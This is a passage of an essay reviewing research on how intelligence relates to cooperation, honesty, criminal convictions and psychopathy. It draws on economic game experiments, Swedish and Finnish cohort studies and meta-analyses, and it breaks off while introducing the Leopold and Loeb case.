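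Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel (2014), in *Average player traits as predictors of cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma*, measured ability directly. Students at George Mason University played ten rounds with one partner, for $1.50, $1, $0.25 or nothing per round. They knew the game would end after the tenth round, so the threshold formula does not apply. A selfish player has no reason to cooperate in the last round. If both players see this, neither has a reason to cooperate in the ninth round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Students still cooperated 40% of the time.

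Pairs with higher average Raven scores cooperated more. A student's own score also predicted whether they would keep cooperation going into the second round. But the experiments that Al-Ubaydli and colleagues review often found little or no link between a person's intelligence and their own rate of cooperation. A clever player whose partner keeps defecting will soon defect too, so individual rates depend heavily on the partner. Comparing pairs partly avoids this problem, but the results are also mixed. In one study, twins played 100 rounds against each other, and the correlation between a pair's average IQ and how often both cooperated was 0.31. An older experiment with 150 rounds found a correlation of only 0.1, which was not statistically significant.

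These studies all compare people who already differ in ability, and such people also differ in many other ways. Duffy and Smith instead varied how much attention players could spare, in a 2012 experiment described by Al-Ubaydli and colleagues. During a four-player dilemma, some players had to remember a seven-digit number and others only a two-digit number. Players with the two-digit number tended to cooperate more in the early rounds and to switch to defection faster in the last five. The evidence is statistically weak, but it fits the view that spare mental capacity helps people see when cooperation pays and when it no longer does.

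### When players know who is less able

In most of these games, players didn't know how intelligent their partners were. Outside the laboratory, people usually have some idea, and they may treat a partner they consider unintelligent differently.

In *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2022), Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos compared groups of mixed IQ with groups sorted by IQ. Cooperation and average earnings were higher overall in the mixed groups. Students with lower IQs did better in the mixed groups than in the sorted ones, and students with higher IQs did worse. The students with higher IQs used punishment to teach their partners to cooperate, but stopped cooperating if their partners made too many errors.

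*Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2023) examined what happens when players know roughly how their partner scored on an intelligence test. After taking a Raven test, 100 students in Germany played the prisoner's dilemma in six sessions, with the same payoffs as at Warwick and a 0.75 chance of another round. In some sessions, players saw their own score and a narrow range containing their partner's score, with no label identifying the scores as a measure of intelligence. In the other sessions, that part of the screen was blank.

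Players who could see that their partner had scored lower were less likely to open by cooperating. Disclosing the scores cut their odds of doing so by almost 80%, a fall of about 12.5 percentage points in probability, and the fall was larger when the scores differed more. The evidence for lower-scoring players was weaker. They changed their opening moves less and, as a result, earned about 2.3 units less in first rounds. The higher scorers did not earn significantly more, so their distrust cost their partners money without clearly benefiting them.

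The same researchers had 170 other students play the battle of the sexes, with payoffs of 48 and 25. When players could see the scores, the abler partner in a pair insisted more often on the outcome that paid him 48. Pairs coordinated less often, and the less able partner got his preferred outcome less often. With another 160 students, the researchers cut the smaller payoff from 25 to 12. This time the abler players did not push harder when they could see the scores, and the less able partners got their preferred outcome more often. Lambrecht and colleagues suggest that the less able had more to lose by giving way, so their partners expected resistance. Both players in these games had equal power to refuse, which a much weaker party would not have.

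These results make it harder to explain the Warwick findings by good will. If clever people were simply kinder, learning that a partner was less able should not have made them less cooperative. But a player who expects a partner to make costly mistakes has a selfish reason to be wary.

### When cooperation does not pay

Single-round games are a better test of concern for others, because players can't gain later by behaving well. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues describe one that Burks and colleagues ran with trainee truck drivers in 2009. Two players each had $5. The first could send the second all of it or nothing, and the experimenter doubled any money sent. The second could then send back up to $5, which the experimenter also doubled.

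Trainees with higher Raven scores were more likely to send their $5. Jones, in a popular account of the experiment, calls this "playing nice", but it could equally be a good investment, because the first player profits whenever the second returns more than $2.50. The second player's choice is more informative, since returning money could only reduce his own earnings. Trainees with higher scores returned more than others if they had received the $5, and less if they had not. A purely selfish player would have returned nothing in either case, so this is some evidence that higher scorers were fairer to people who had been fair to them. The finding is not secure, though, because among the similar experiments that Al-Ubaydli and colleagues review, one found only a weak positive link between intelligence and returning money, and another found a slightly negative link that was not statistically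 significant.

Economists also study giving with the dictator game, in which one player divides money with a stranger who has no say. Chen, Chiu and colleagues (2013), in *Too Smart to Be Selfish?*, found that students with higher SAT mathematics scores gave more, but students in the same sample with higher college grades gave less. Grades reflect effort and ambition as well as ability, which may explain the difference. Still, because the result depends on the measure used, it is poor evidence for any general rule about intelligence and giving.

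Some psychologists have suggested that thinking makes people more selfish. Cooperation usually pays in daily life, so people may cooperate by habit and realize only on reflection that it doesn't pay in an anonymous game. Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed*, tested this idea with groups of four. Each player decided how much money to put into a common pot, which the researchers doubled and divided equally, so players got back only half of any money they themselves put in. People who had to decide within ten seconds contributed more than people who had to wait.

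In a *Registered Replication Report*, Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment in 21 laboratories. People under time pressure contributed 0.37 percentage points less than those who had to wait, which is practically no difference. About two thirds of the hurried participants missed the deadline. When the researchers left out everyone who broke the time rules, the hurried group appeared to contribute about 10 percentage points more. But people who answer in time may differ from those who don't, so leaving out the slow ones undoes the random assignment that made the two groups comparable. The replication gives no good reason to think that reflection makes people selfish or generous.

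The best evidence that more intelligent people behave better when it is against their own interest comes from a study of honesty. Ruffle and Tobol (2017), in *Clever Enough to Tell the Truth*, asked 427 Israeli soldiers to roll a die in private and report the number. Each point let a soldier leave the base half an hour earlier. Nobody could tell whether a particular soldier had lied, but honest reports average 3.5, so a higher average in a group is a sign of lying. Soldiers with higher scores on the army's entrance test were more honest on average, and the pattern was similar among 156 civilians who rolled for cash. Selfish calculation does not easily explain this, although a clever soldier might avoid reporting a six because it looks suspicious. Soldiers with higher scores may also have had better jobs in the army and so been less eager to leave early, but that would not explain the civilians'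 results.

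## Are more intelligent people less likely to commit crimes?

Experiments with dice and small sums leave out assault, burglary and most other behaviour that makes people call someone bad. Court records include such behaviour and provide the strongest evidence that more intelligent people behave better. According to *Intelligence and Crime*, an encyclopedia article, delinquents and criminals score 8 to 10 IQ points lower on average than other people, and the correlation between IQ and criminal behaviour is about −0.20. That correlation is modest, but it is stronger than those from the personality questionnaires, which were almost zero for agreeableness and honesty-humility.

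### Conviction rates at each level of ability

The best data come from the Nordic countries, where the armed forces tested most young men and researchers can link the scores to court records. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?*, studied 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975 who had taken the army's intelligence test at about 18. They searched court records from 1973 to 2009 for convictions for violent crimes such as assault, robbery or homicide, but left out sexual offences.

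Among men who had a brother in the study, those with a violent conviction averaged 3.8 on a nine-point ability scale and those without one averaged 5.2, a gap of about 10 IQ points. The conviction rate fell at every step up the scale. Frisell and colleagues modelled each man as having a hidden propensity to be convicted, and estimated that it falls by 0.19 standard deviations with each extra point of ability. The table shows approximate conviction rates calculated from that estimate for men with full brothers, 6.6% of whom had a violent conviction. These modelled rates are slightly higher than the actual rates at both ends of the scale.

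| Ability score | Approximate IQ | Estimated share with a violent conviction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 74 | 21% |
| 3 | 81–89 | 11% |
| 5 | 96–104 | 6% |
| 7 | 111–119 | 2.5% |
| 9 | above 126 | 1% |

Men with the lowest score were far more likely to have a violent conviction than men with the highest, although about four in five of the lowest scorers had none.

Joseph Schwartz and colleagues (2015) found a similar trend for other kinds of crime in *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort*. They had test scores for 21,513 Finnish men born in 1987, and nine measures of offending from official records. Men in the bottom three of nine ability bands were 3.6 times as likely to have a felony conviction by age 21 as men in the top three, according to a passage from the study quoted in Thompson's *Dull minds and criminal acts* (2015).

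The Finnish trend was close to a straight line but bent at both ends. The psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams points out in *Smarter People Commit Less Crime* that men in the lowest band often offended slightly less than those in the next band up, and that the decline levelled off or reversed slightly at the top. An older Finnish cohort, born in 1966, shows the bend at the bottom more clearly. *Juvenile Delinquency, Education, and Mental Disability* (1994) reports that 6% of the young men in that cohort acquired a criminal record between the ages of 15 and 22. The figure was 15% for those who had an IQ between 71 and 84 or attended special schools, 11% for those with an IQ between 50 and 70, and zero for those below 50. People with severe disabilities often live under supervision, and committing a crime takes some ability.

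### Comparing brothers

Intelligent children often grow up in richer and calmer homes, which might explain the difference in convictions. Researchers usually try to rule this out by adjusting for income and similar measures. When Frisell and colleagues adjusted for family income, single motherhood and town size, their coefficient fell only from 0.19 to 0.18. But these measures don't capture how parents treated their children, such as whether they hit them or read to them.

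Brothers who grow up together share much of this background, whether or not anyone has measured it. If the background explained the whole association, the more intelligent of two brothers would be as likely to end up in court as the other. Two earlier studies compared siblings, one with 105 delinquents in 1936 and the other with 411 young twins. Neither found a significant link between intelligence and offending within families, but they may have been too small to detect one. Frisell and colleagues had data on 119,195 pairs of full brothers.

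Within those pairs, the coefficient fell from 0.19 to 0.10. For two unrelated men, one who scores 3 on the army's test and one who scores 7, the estimated chances of a violent conviction are about 11% and 2.5%. If the two men are brothers, the smaller coefficient gives about 8% and 4%, so the lower-scoring brother is still roughly twice as likely to have a conviction.

About half of the association therefore remains, and the true share is probably larger, because errors in the test weaken the association more when brothers are compared. Brothers tend to have similar ability, so the real differences between them are smaller, but they don't share random errors, such as those caused by a bad night's sleep before the test. If random error makes up 10% of the variance in men's scores, it makes up about 20% of the variance in the differences between brothers. Frisell and colleagues calculated that,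 for a test as reliable as this one probably was, the coefficient would have dropped to between 0.14 and 0.17 even if family background played no part. The 0.10 they observed is about 60% to 70% of that.

Frisell and colleagues also compared half-brothers. The coefficient was 0.16 for those who grew up apart, a reduction that error in the test could explain by itself, and 0.13 for those who grew up together. The association therefore shrinks more when brothers share more of their upbringing, and they suspect that parenting is part of the reason.

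Comparing brothers cannot rule out every other explanation. Full brothers share only about half of the genes that differ between people, so genes that affect both ability and conduct could still produce some of the remaining link between them. Impulsiveness is about as heritable as intelligence and could be the real cause. When brothers differ a lot in ability, the reason may be an illness that only one of them had, and that illness may also have affected his behaviour directly.

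A newer Swedish study reached a similar result with men who had a convicted parent. Sofi Oskarsson and colleagues followed nearly 500,000 of them, some for up to 48 years, according to Örebro University's *Why some avoid crime despite troubled childhoods* (2025). Depending on the type of crime, men in the highest of five ability groups were convicted at 0.18 to 0.40 times the rate of men in the lowest. The association weakened somewhat when the researchers compared brothers, but most of it remained.

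Trouble with the law probably isn't the main reason offenders score lower on intelligence tests, though it might contribute, since a boy who skips school learns less and may not try hard on an army test. When Oskarsson and colleagues kept only men whose first conviction, if any, came after the test, the results hardly changed. *Explaining the relation between IQ and delinquency* studied 13-year-old boys in a high-risk group and found no support for delinquency lowering IQ scores. The link between IQ and delinquency in that group also remained after adjusting for race, class and how hard the boys seemed to be trying.

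### Why ability might reduce crime

School failure is one possible explanation for the link between low intelligence and crime. A child who finds lessons hard gets poor marks, comes to dislike school and begins to stay away. He then has long unsupervised days, and later few qualifications. The main effect is that he risks less by committing crimes, although a boy who feels humiliated at school may also come to care less about its rules. Frisell and colleagues cite evidence that low IQ and serious behaviour problems already go together before children start school, so school failure can't be the whole explanation.

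Intelligent people may also commit fewer crimes because they think further ahead. Suppose two people are deciding whether to steal £200, and neither considers the harm to the owner. A thief would have a 20% chance of being punished next year, and each of them would pay £2,000 to avoid that punishment, so the expected cost is £400. The one who gives next year's losses 80% of the weight of today's counts that cost as £320 and doesn't steal, while the one who gives them 40% counts it as £160 and steals.

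Stewart-Williams lists self-control and foresight among the likely reasons why intelligent people offend less. Self-control is less convincing, because personality research shows almost no correlation between intelligence and conscientiousness, the trait that includes self-control. Foresight seems more plausible. A disorganised person can still see what a criminal record would do to him, and in the repeated games at Warwick the more intelligent students were better at giving up a small gain now to avoid a larger loss later.

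Intelligent people also tend to have better legal ways of getting what they want. An engineer has less use for the proceeds of a burglary than an unemployed man does, and would lose more if convicted. This explanation, too, concerns only what people stand to gain or lose. If having legal alternatives matters a great deal, intelligence should help most where circumstances push people towards crime, and there is some evidence that it does. Farrington, Ttofi and Piquero (2016), in *Risk, promotive, and protective factors in youth offending*, found that high intelligence protected boys against the effects of poor child-rearing. Similarly, in pooled results from long-running studies, higher intelligence went with 2.3 times the odds of low offending in high-risk groups, but only 1.3 times in low-risk groups, and the low-risk result was not statistically significant. In Sweden, however, Oskarsson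 and colleagues found the association in men without a convicted parent as well.

Intelligence could also change what people approve of or care about. *Mediating the Low Verbal Intelligence–Early Adult Offending Relationship With Pro-Aggression Attitudes* treats approval of aggression as one route from low verbal ability to crime. For example, a boy who loses arguments may come to approve of force. The same article cites a meta-analysis of 131 studies in which offenders averaged 85.9 on verbal tests and 93.0 on non-verbal ones, which suggests that verbal ability is especially important. But Schwartz and colleagues found no special role for verbal ability in Finland, where verbal, mathematical and spatial scores all predicted offending to a similar degree.

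Part of the association may also come from early conditions that harm both ability and behaviour, rather than from any effect of intelligence. *Childhood adversity is linked to cognitive ability* (2026), from the University of Southern Denmark, describes a study of more than 360,000 Danish men, in which those whose childhoods included lasting poverty, illness or insecurity had lower average IQs. Genes may matter as well. Among more than a million Swedish men, those whose fathers had criminal records tended to score lower on ability tests. *Sons’ Intelligence Linked to Fathers’ Criminal History*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that genes shared by father and son explain this link, not the father's behaviour.

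Adoption studies can also test whether the home affects crime. *Home environment conditions during childhood and psychosocial outcomes across three generations* compared the families of Swedish siblings, some adopted and others raised by their biological parents. The adopted siblings' children had a conviction rate 15% to 18% lower than their cousins'. They also scored slightly higher on intelligence tests, though this was clear only in the larger of two samples. So a better home can apparently reduce crime, and perhaps raise ability a little, even a generation later. The comparisons between brothers suggest that shared homes explain a minority of the link between intelligence and crime, but genes or events that affect only one brother could explain most of it.

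### Do clever offenders just avoid getting caught?

A conviction requires someone to report the crime, the police to find the offender and a court to find him guilty. A clever offender may be better at avoiding each of these, and Frisell and colleagues think this probably explains part of their result. Less intelligent offenders may be easier to identify and less able to deceive an interrogator.

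A difference in how often offenders are convicted would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. If the Finnish men in the top and bottom bands had committed felonies equally often, the courts would have had to convict those in the bottom bands 3.6 times as often.

Researchers can test whether less intelligent offenders are just caught more often by asking people about their offences, including those nobody found out about. Moffitt and Silva (1988), in *IQ and delinquency*, compared 13-year-olds with a police record for delinquency, delinquent 13-year-olds unknown to the police, and others with no history of delinquency. If the police mostly caught the less intelligent offenders, the undetected group should have had higher IQs than the detected one. The two groups did not differ significantly, and both scored below the non-delinquent children. *Neuropsychological Tests Predicting Persistent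 Male Delinquency* reports that boys' test scores at 13 predicted later delinquency, whether the measure of delinquency came from the police, the courts or the boys themselves.

These findings make it hard to argue that differences in detection explain the association for ordinary youth crime. They are much less informative about adults, because hiding a fraud from an auditor takes much more planning than hiding a theft from a shop, and clever 13-year-olds have had few chances to commit that kind of fraud.

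### Oleson's high-IQ offenders

For *Criminal Genius* (2016), the criminologist James Oleson asked 465 adults with an average IQ of 148.7 and 756 others with an average of 115.4 whether they had ever committed any of 72 offences, from abusing work privileges to homicide. The high-IQ group reported more offending, with higher rates for 50 of the 72 offences. Oleson and Chappell (2012) looked at eight violent offences in the same data and found that the high-IQ group reported more of them and more arrests, but fewer convictions. This fits the suspicion that clever people fare better in interrogation and in court.

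The study does not overturn the population results. The comparison group's average IQ was higher than that of about 85% of the population, so Oleson was comparing clever people with extremely clever ones. Most of the decline in offending that the Swedish and Finnish researchers found is at lower IQs. Oleson also deliberately recruited prisoners for the high-IQ group, while the comparison group consisted of students. That alone would raise the high-IQ group's offending rates.

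Most of the high-IQ participants belonged to a society for people with exceptional scores, according to Quartz. People who join such societies and fill in long questionnaires about their crimes may be unusual in other ways. The Mensa members who scored well on honesty-humility were also a selected group, and their results suggested the opposite. Oleson also had to estimate some IQs from education or occupation. His categories are broad, and the eight "violent" offences include attempted suicide and carrying a concealed weapon.

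Still, his participants admitted to offences that never reached a court, and almost nobody else has asked such people about theirs. His results and the levelling off at the top of the Finnish data are a reason to doubt that crime keeps falling as IQ rises beyond 130.

### Fraud and other crimes of position

Falsifying a company's accounts requires access to them, which employers give mostly to people with qualifications. So intelligence may reduce the need to steal while providing better opportunities for it. Oleson's data fit this. According to his trend line, about 53% of people in his lowest IQ band, around 100, had committed some white-collar crime, and the share rose by about 3 percentage points with each ten-point band. But the offences range from insider trading to copying copyrighted material, which many people do without thinking of it as a crime, and the bands run up to an IQ of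 190, far beyond what tests measure reliably.

We do not know whether able people are more honest than others when they have the same chance to steal. The large Nordic studies do not settle this, because Frisell and colleagues counted only violent crime, and Schwartz and colleagues stopped at age 21, before most people hold jobs they could exploit for much gain. A fair test would compare people of different ability in the same kind of job, such as accountants with equal access to clients' money, and would have to find the frauds that auditors missed.

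### What a clean record shows about character

A lower conviction rate does mean that fewer people get robbed or beaten, and the people spared benefit just as much if the reason was prudence. Higher intelligence does predict less crime under ordinary conditions, where there are police and courts and people have something to lose. The comparisons between brothers make it likely that ability itself contributes to this association.

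The link between intelligence and lower crime is weaker evidence about what people care about. Foresight and good legal options would keep a selfish person out of prison as well as a kind one, and those explanations have more support than the idea that intelligence makes people disapprove of aggression. Someone who obeys the law only because of the consequences of breaking it should behave worse once those consequences disappear, for instance when he gains control of the accounts and of the people who check them. Conviction records rarely cover that situation, and they leave out harmful conduct that is legal.

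In the money experiments, the more intelligent students at Warwick mostly followed the incentives, but the higher-scoring Israeli soldiers were more honest even though nobody could have caught them. Intelligent people probably refrain from crime both because of incentives and because they are honest, and we can't tell which from a clean criminal record.

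## Are psychopaths unusually intelligent?

Psychopathic people score slightly lower than others on intelligence tests on average, although films have encouraged the idea that they are usually brilliant. But the link between psychopathy and lower intelligence is so weak that any large country probably contains thousands of people who are both highly intelligent and highly psychopathic. People who object that there are brilliant sociopaths often have in mind someone who feels no guilt but is careful enough to keep a clean criminal record, and such people can exist.

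### Where the idea comes from

In *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley described people who seemed charming and sane but lied, cheated and ruined their own lives without apparent shame. According to Noba, a publisher of free psychology textbooks, Cleckley based his 16 diagnostic criteria on case summaries of hospital patients. One criterion was charm combined with "good intelligence".

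Cleckley's patients were not a representative sample. His book presents 15 of them in detail (*Cleckley's psychopaths*), and Kavish, Bergstrøm and colleagues (2020) mention doubts about whether they were typical in *Examining the association between childhood cognitive ability and psychopathic traits*. Michels (2021) thinks Cleckley was mostly describing an intellectual pose, not real ability (*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*). Cleckley's method may also have favoured clever patients. A dull, surly man with no conscience was unlikely to strike a psychiatrist as wearing a mask of sanity, so he was less likely to end up in the book.

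Fiction then portrayed the psychopath as a genius. *Hannibal Lecter*, an article in the Spanish science magazine *Mètode*, traces the modern image to Thomas Harris's cannibal psychiatrist, whom Anthony Hopkins played in *The Silence of the Lambs* (1991). Later films copied him with killers who plan everything and stay calm, such as John Doe in *Seven* and Jigsaw in *Saw*.

### How psychologists measure psychopathy

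The standard measure of psychopathy is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare developed for use with prisoners. A trained rater interviews the person, reads his files and gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of 20 items. Researchers often classify people as psychopaths if they score 30 or more out of 40. That cutoff is a convention, because psychopathy seems to vary by degree, as height does.

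The items fall into four groups, called facets. The interpersonal facet covers superficial charm, grandiosity, lying and manipulation. The affective facet covers callousness, lack of remorse and failure to accept responsibility. The lifestyle facet covers impulsiveness, a need for stimulation and a lack of long-term goals. The antisocial facet covers early behaviour problems and varied crimes. A fraudster who scores mostly for lying and callousness can therefore reach a similar total to a robber who scores mostly for impulsiveness and his criminal record. None of the items is about intelligence, so the checklist doesn't make psychopaths clever or dull by definition.

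Researchers also use self-report questionnaires. These let them study people who have no prison files, such as students and office workers, but they depend on the honesty of people who may lie habitually. Some questionnaires measure boldness, meaning social confidence and calm under stress. Psychologists disagree about whether boldness is part of psychopathy, since many kind people are bold.

Antisocial personality disorder is a diagnosis based mainly on behaviour. American psychiatrists added it to their diagnostic manual in 1980, and chose behavioural criteria largely because they thought personality traits were too hard to assess reliably. The diagnosis requires evidence of serious misconduct before the age of 15. A man who has stolen and fought since he was 13 may therefore qualify even if he loves his family and feels ashamed, while a charming, callous executive who behaved well at school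 does not. Only a small share of people with the diagnosis score high enough on a psychopathy measure to count as psychopaths.

### What the meta-analyses found

*Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019) combined 94 studies, with 46,784 participants in total. Intelligence correlated at −0.07 with psychopathy, based on 105 correlations and about 27,000 people. It correlated at −0.13 with both antisocial personality disorder and conduct disorder, a diagnosis for children who persistently break rules and harm others. These two correlations are not reliably different from the one for psychopathy.

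A correlation of −0.07 means that intelligence and psychopathy share about 0.5% of their variance. In a meta-analysis of 143 studies of the "dark triad" (psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism), Michels obtained almost the same result for psychopathy, −0.075, from 152 correlations covering 34,253 people. Narcissism and Machiavellianism each had a correlation of 0.02 with intelligence, which is not distinguishable from zero. The two meta-analyses share many studies, so they are not independent.

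Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found practically the same negative correlation between psychopathy and intelligence in prisons and similar institutions (−0.08) as in samples from the general community (−0.06). If the correlation were negative only because clever psychopaths stay out of prison, where much of the research takes place, it should disappear or become positive in the community samples. However, those samples include few people with very high psychopathy scores, so they are a weak test of whether the most extreme cases are unusually clever.

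The correlation was −0.19 in samples of women but only −0.03, and not statistically significant, in samples of men. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues did not expect this difference and warn readers not to rely on it until others have repeated it. Results also varied between studies far more than chance would explain, so −0.07 is an average of quite different results.

Michels found a much stronger link, a correlation of −0.32, after pooling the original scores of 966 participants from seven studies. Most of the studies had correlations of around −0.1 when analysed separately. Michels suggests that each study covered too narrow a range of people to show the full relationship. But pooling can also create a correlation. Suppose the participants in one study come from a youth prison, where psychopathy scores are high and IQs are low, and those in another have lower psychopathy scores and higher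 IQs. The combined data will show a negative correlation even if there is none within either group. Michels considers the result from more than a hundred studies more credible, and that seems right.

Michels also checked these pooled scores for a curve, which might appear if psychopathy rose again among very intelligent people. There was little sign of one, since the best curve explained 11.3% of the variance in IQ and a straight line explained 10.4%. But the participants' average IQ was only 93. If their scores were normally distributed, only about three of the 966 had an IQ above 130.

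### Charm, callousness and recklessness

The small overall correlation partly hides differences between the facets. The table shows Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues' results for overall IQ. The confidence interval is the range of average correlations that fit the data reasonably well.

| Facet | Correlation with IQ | 95% confidence interval | Correlations pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | 0.14 | 0.00 to 0.28 | 11 |
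| Affective | −0.16 | −0.27 to −0.05 | 12 |
| Lifestyle | −0.05 | −0.17 to 0.06 | 11 |
| Antisocial | −0.12 | −0.33 to 0.10 | 6 |

The correlation of 0.14 between the interpersonal facet and overall IQ fits the popular image best, since it suggests that charming, manipulative people are slightly more intelligent than average. But it is barely statistically significant, and the same facet had no significant correlation with verbal ability (−0.03) or non-verbal ability (0.05). Overall IQ combines these abilities, so a real correlation of 0.14 should have shown up in at least one of them. The three figures probably differ because they come from different sets of studies. Michels also found no relationship between this facet and intelligence, so the true correlation is probably close to zero.

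Callousness and lack of remorse show the clearest negative correlation with overall IQ, and they also correlate negatively with verbal ability (−0.18) and non-verbal ability (−0.12). This is among the better evidence that intelligent people care more about others, and it is stronger than the evidence from personality questionnaires, where agreeableness has no correlation with intelligence. The correlation with overall IQ is still small, at under 3% of shared variance. It may also exaggerate the difference, because raters judge remorse partly from an interview, and an articulate man can express regret more convincingly whether he feels it or not.

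Impulsiveness and antisocial behaviour are inconsistently linked to overall IQ but more clearly linked to lower verbal ability, with correlations of −0.19 for the lifestyle facet of psychopathy and −0.18 for the antisocial facet. When Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues combined these two facets, the correlation with overall IQ was −0.09, compared with 0.01 for the interpersonal and affective facets combined. Psychopaths' low average scores therefore reflect, in large part, the same kind of rule-breaking that appears in crime records.

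Most of these studies measured intelligence and psychopathy at about the same time, so a life of drugs, fights and missed schooling could have lowered the test scores. Kavish and colleagues avoided this by using a study that has followed boys from a working-class area of London since the early 1960s. The boys took intelligence tests at age 8, and 292 of them had psychopathy ratings at 48. Boys with lower scores became slightly more callous, impulsive and antisocial men, even after the researchers adjusted for their fathers' occupations. The associations were mostly around 0.2. Childhood intelligence did not predict the interpersonal facet, which is another reason to doubt the positive figure in the table.

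The studies of boldness found a positive correlation with intelligence of 0.15, though from only six results. Psychopaths will therefore look somewhat more intelligent if psychopathy is defined to include boldness than if it covers only callousness and misconduct. This matters for claims about successful psychopaths, which often depend on boldness.

### Are psychopaths better at reading people?

Ordinary IQ tests, with tasks such as visual puzzles, might miss the kind of intelligence that a manipulator needs. Hannibal Lecter, for example, frightens people by knowing what they feel.

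*The relationship between trait psychopathy and emotional intelligence*, by Megías, Gómez-Leal and colleagues, combined 13 studies with 2,401 participants. It included only studies that tested emotional intelligence with problems to solve, because people's own opinion of how well they understand others is a poor guide. All 13 studies used the same test, which covers recognising, understanding and managing emotions. Scores correlated at −0.21 with psychopathy, so more psychopathic people tended to do worse, and the link was about three times as strong as the one between psychopathy and general intelligence. Without the four studies that used Hare's checklist, the correlation between psychopathy and emotional intelligence was −0.28.

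This gives some support to Scott Sumner's reported view that psychopaths lack empathy because something is missing from their cognition. But the deficit is far from universal. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.21 implies that about 28% of the most psychopathic 1% of people have above-average emotional intelligence. Also, most participants in these studies were ordinary volunteers, not people with severe psychopathic traits.

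Low scores are hard to interpret too. A person may choose a poor way of comforting a friend because he can't work out a better one, or because he doesn't care how the friend feels. *Psychopathic meanness is associated with fewer over-mentalizing errors* (2025) found that meaner participants were better at inferring what others think and feel, while bolder or more impulsive participants were not. One study can't outweigh 13, but it tested something narrower. Some callous people may read others well and not mind hurting them. Whether they also understand why hurting people is wrong is a separate question.

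### How many psychopaths are highly intelligent?

The average is a poor guide to how many people are both psychopathic and highly intelligent. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021), a review of earlier studies, estimated that 4.5% of adults are psychopaths. The figure depends heavily on the test used, and according to Mètode, the review's estimate from Hare's checklist was about 1.2%. Suppose that "psychopathic" means the top 1% of the trait, that the trait correlates at −0.07 with IQ, and that both follow a bell curve. Four steps then give the share of people with an IQ above 130 who are psychopathic.

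1. People with an IQ above 130 have an average IQ of about 135.6, which is 2.37 standard deviations above the population average.
2. Their average psychopathy score is −0.07 × 2.37 = −0.17, or 0.17 standard deviations below the population average.
3. The top 1% of the trait starts 2.33 standard deviations above the population average. For this group, that is 2.33 + 0.17 = 2.50 above their own average. (Their scores are almost exactly as spread out as everyone else's.)
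4. About 0.6% of a bell curve lies more than 2.50 standard deviations above its average.

So about 0.6% of these highly intelligent people would be psychopathic, compared with 1% if the two traits were unrelated. In a country with 50 million adults, about 1.14 million have an IQ above 130, and roughly 7,100 of them would be psychopathic. Those 7,100 would be 1.4% of the country's 500,000 psychopaths, and the average IQ of all 500,000 would be about 97. Brilliant psychopaths would therefore be rare, but some people would meet one.

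The result depends heavily on the correlation. If the true correlation were −0.32, as in Michels's pooled data, there would be fewer than 700 such people. Among the top 1% on callousness alone, with a correlation of −0.16, there would be about 3,500. Among the top 1% on charm and manipulation, with a correlation of 0.14, there would be about 25,000, though that correlation is probably too high.

These figures are rough because most people in the general population score near the bottom of Hare's checklist, so real scores do not follow a bell curve, and because few studies include many people with an IQ above 130. The calculation still supports the claim that a large country has hundreds or thousands of such people.

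### Successful psychopaths

Psychologists use "successful psychopath" in at least two senses. Some mean a person with strong psychopathic traits who has avoided conviction, and others mean one who has risen to a powerful position. A psychopathic petty thief who never gets caught is successful only in the first sense.

The best-known evidence from business is a 2010 study by Paul Babiak, Craig Neumann and Robert Hare. They assessed 203 corporate professionals whose employers had selected them for management training. About 4% scored 30 or more on Hare's checklist, though that is only eight people. People with higher scores made a better impression as communicators and strategic thinkers but got worse ratings for teamwork and performance, so their charm apparently helped them more than their work did.

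Sanz-García and colleagues also found higher rates of psychopathy in samples from organisations than among students or people in the community, but their review covers only 16 samples. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* mentions much higher published estimates of 6%, 12% and even 21% for certain groups. Such large differences probably reflect how researchers defined psychopathy and whom they studied more than how common it is in workplaces.

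Holding a management job also doesn't mean doing it well. PsyPost's *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* describes a meta-analysis that found psychopathic traits mostly go with worse behaviour at work. The impulsive, antisocial traits accounted for most of the harm. Michels sees no convincing evidence that people with dark traits get ahead at all, so there may be no unusual success for high intelligence to explain.

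In a 2012 study, the psychologist Scott Lilienfeld and his colleagues had historians and biographers rate the personalities of 42 American presidents. Presidents with more "fearless dominance", roughly boldness, tended to be rated better at leadership and handling crises. Impulsive and antisocial traits had no such benefit, and were associated with some signs of failure, such as tolerating unethical behaviour by subordinates. The raters knew most of the presidents only through documents, and they also knew which presidencies had gone well. Even if their ratings are accurate, they link success as president to boldness rather than to the lack of a conscience.

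None of this research shows what intelligence adds to psychopathy. A 2001 study by Adrian Raine and colleagues compared 13 psychopathic men who had avoided conviction with 16 who had not. The unconvicted men did better on a test of flexible thinking, which fits the idea that ability helps psychopaths avoid being caught, but the groups were tiny. Michels notes that nobody has yet established whether intelligence changes how dark traits affect people's success.

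Psychopaths are not especially intelligent on average, but intelligence probably affects how much harm they do, since able people more often get positions of trust, which offer better opportunities for fraud. Highly intelligent psychopaths may therefore do harm far out of proportion to their numbers.

### Leopold and Loeb, and Theodore Kaczynski

Arguments about brilliant sociopaths usually rely on a few famous criminals. Nathan Leopold, aged 19, and Richard Loeb, aged 18, murdered 14-year-old Bobby Franks in Chicago in 1924. Both had already graduated from university, and they had spent months planning what they hoped would be a perfect crime. Leopold dropped his glasses near the body, the police traced them, and both men confessed within about ten days of the murder. Popular accounts often put Leopold's IQ at 210, far above what any test can measure reliably.

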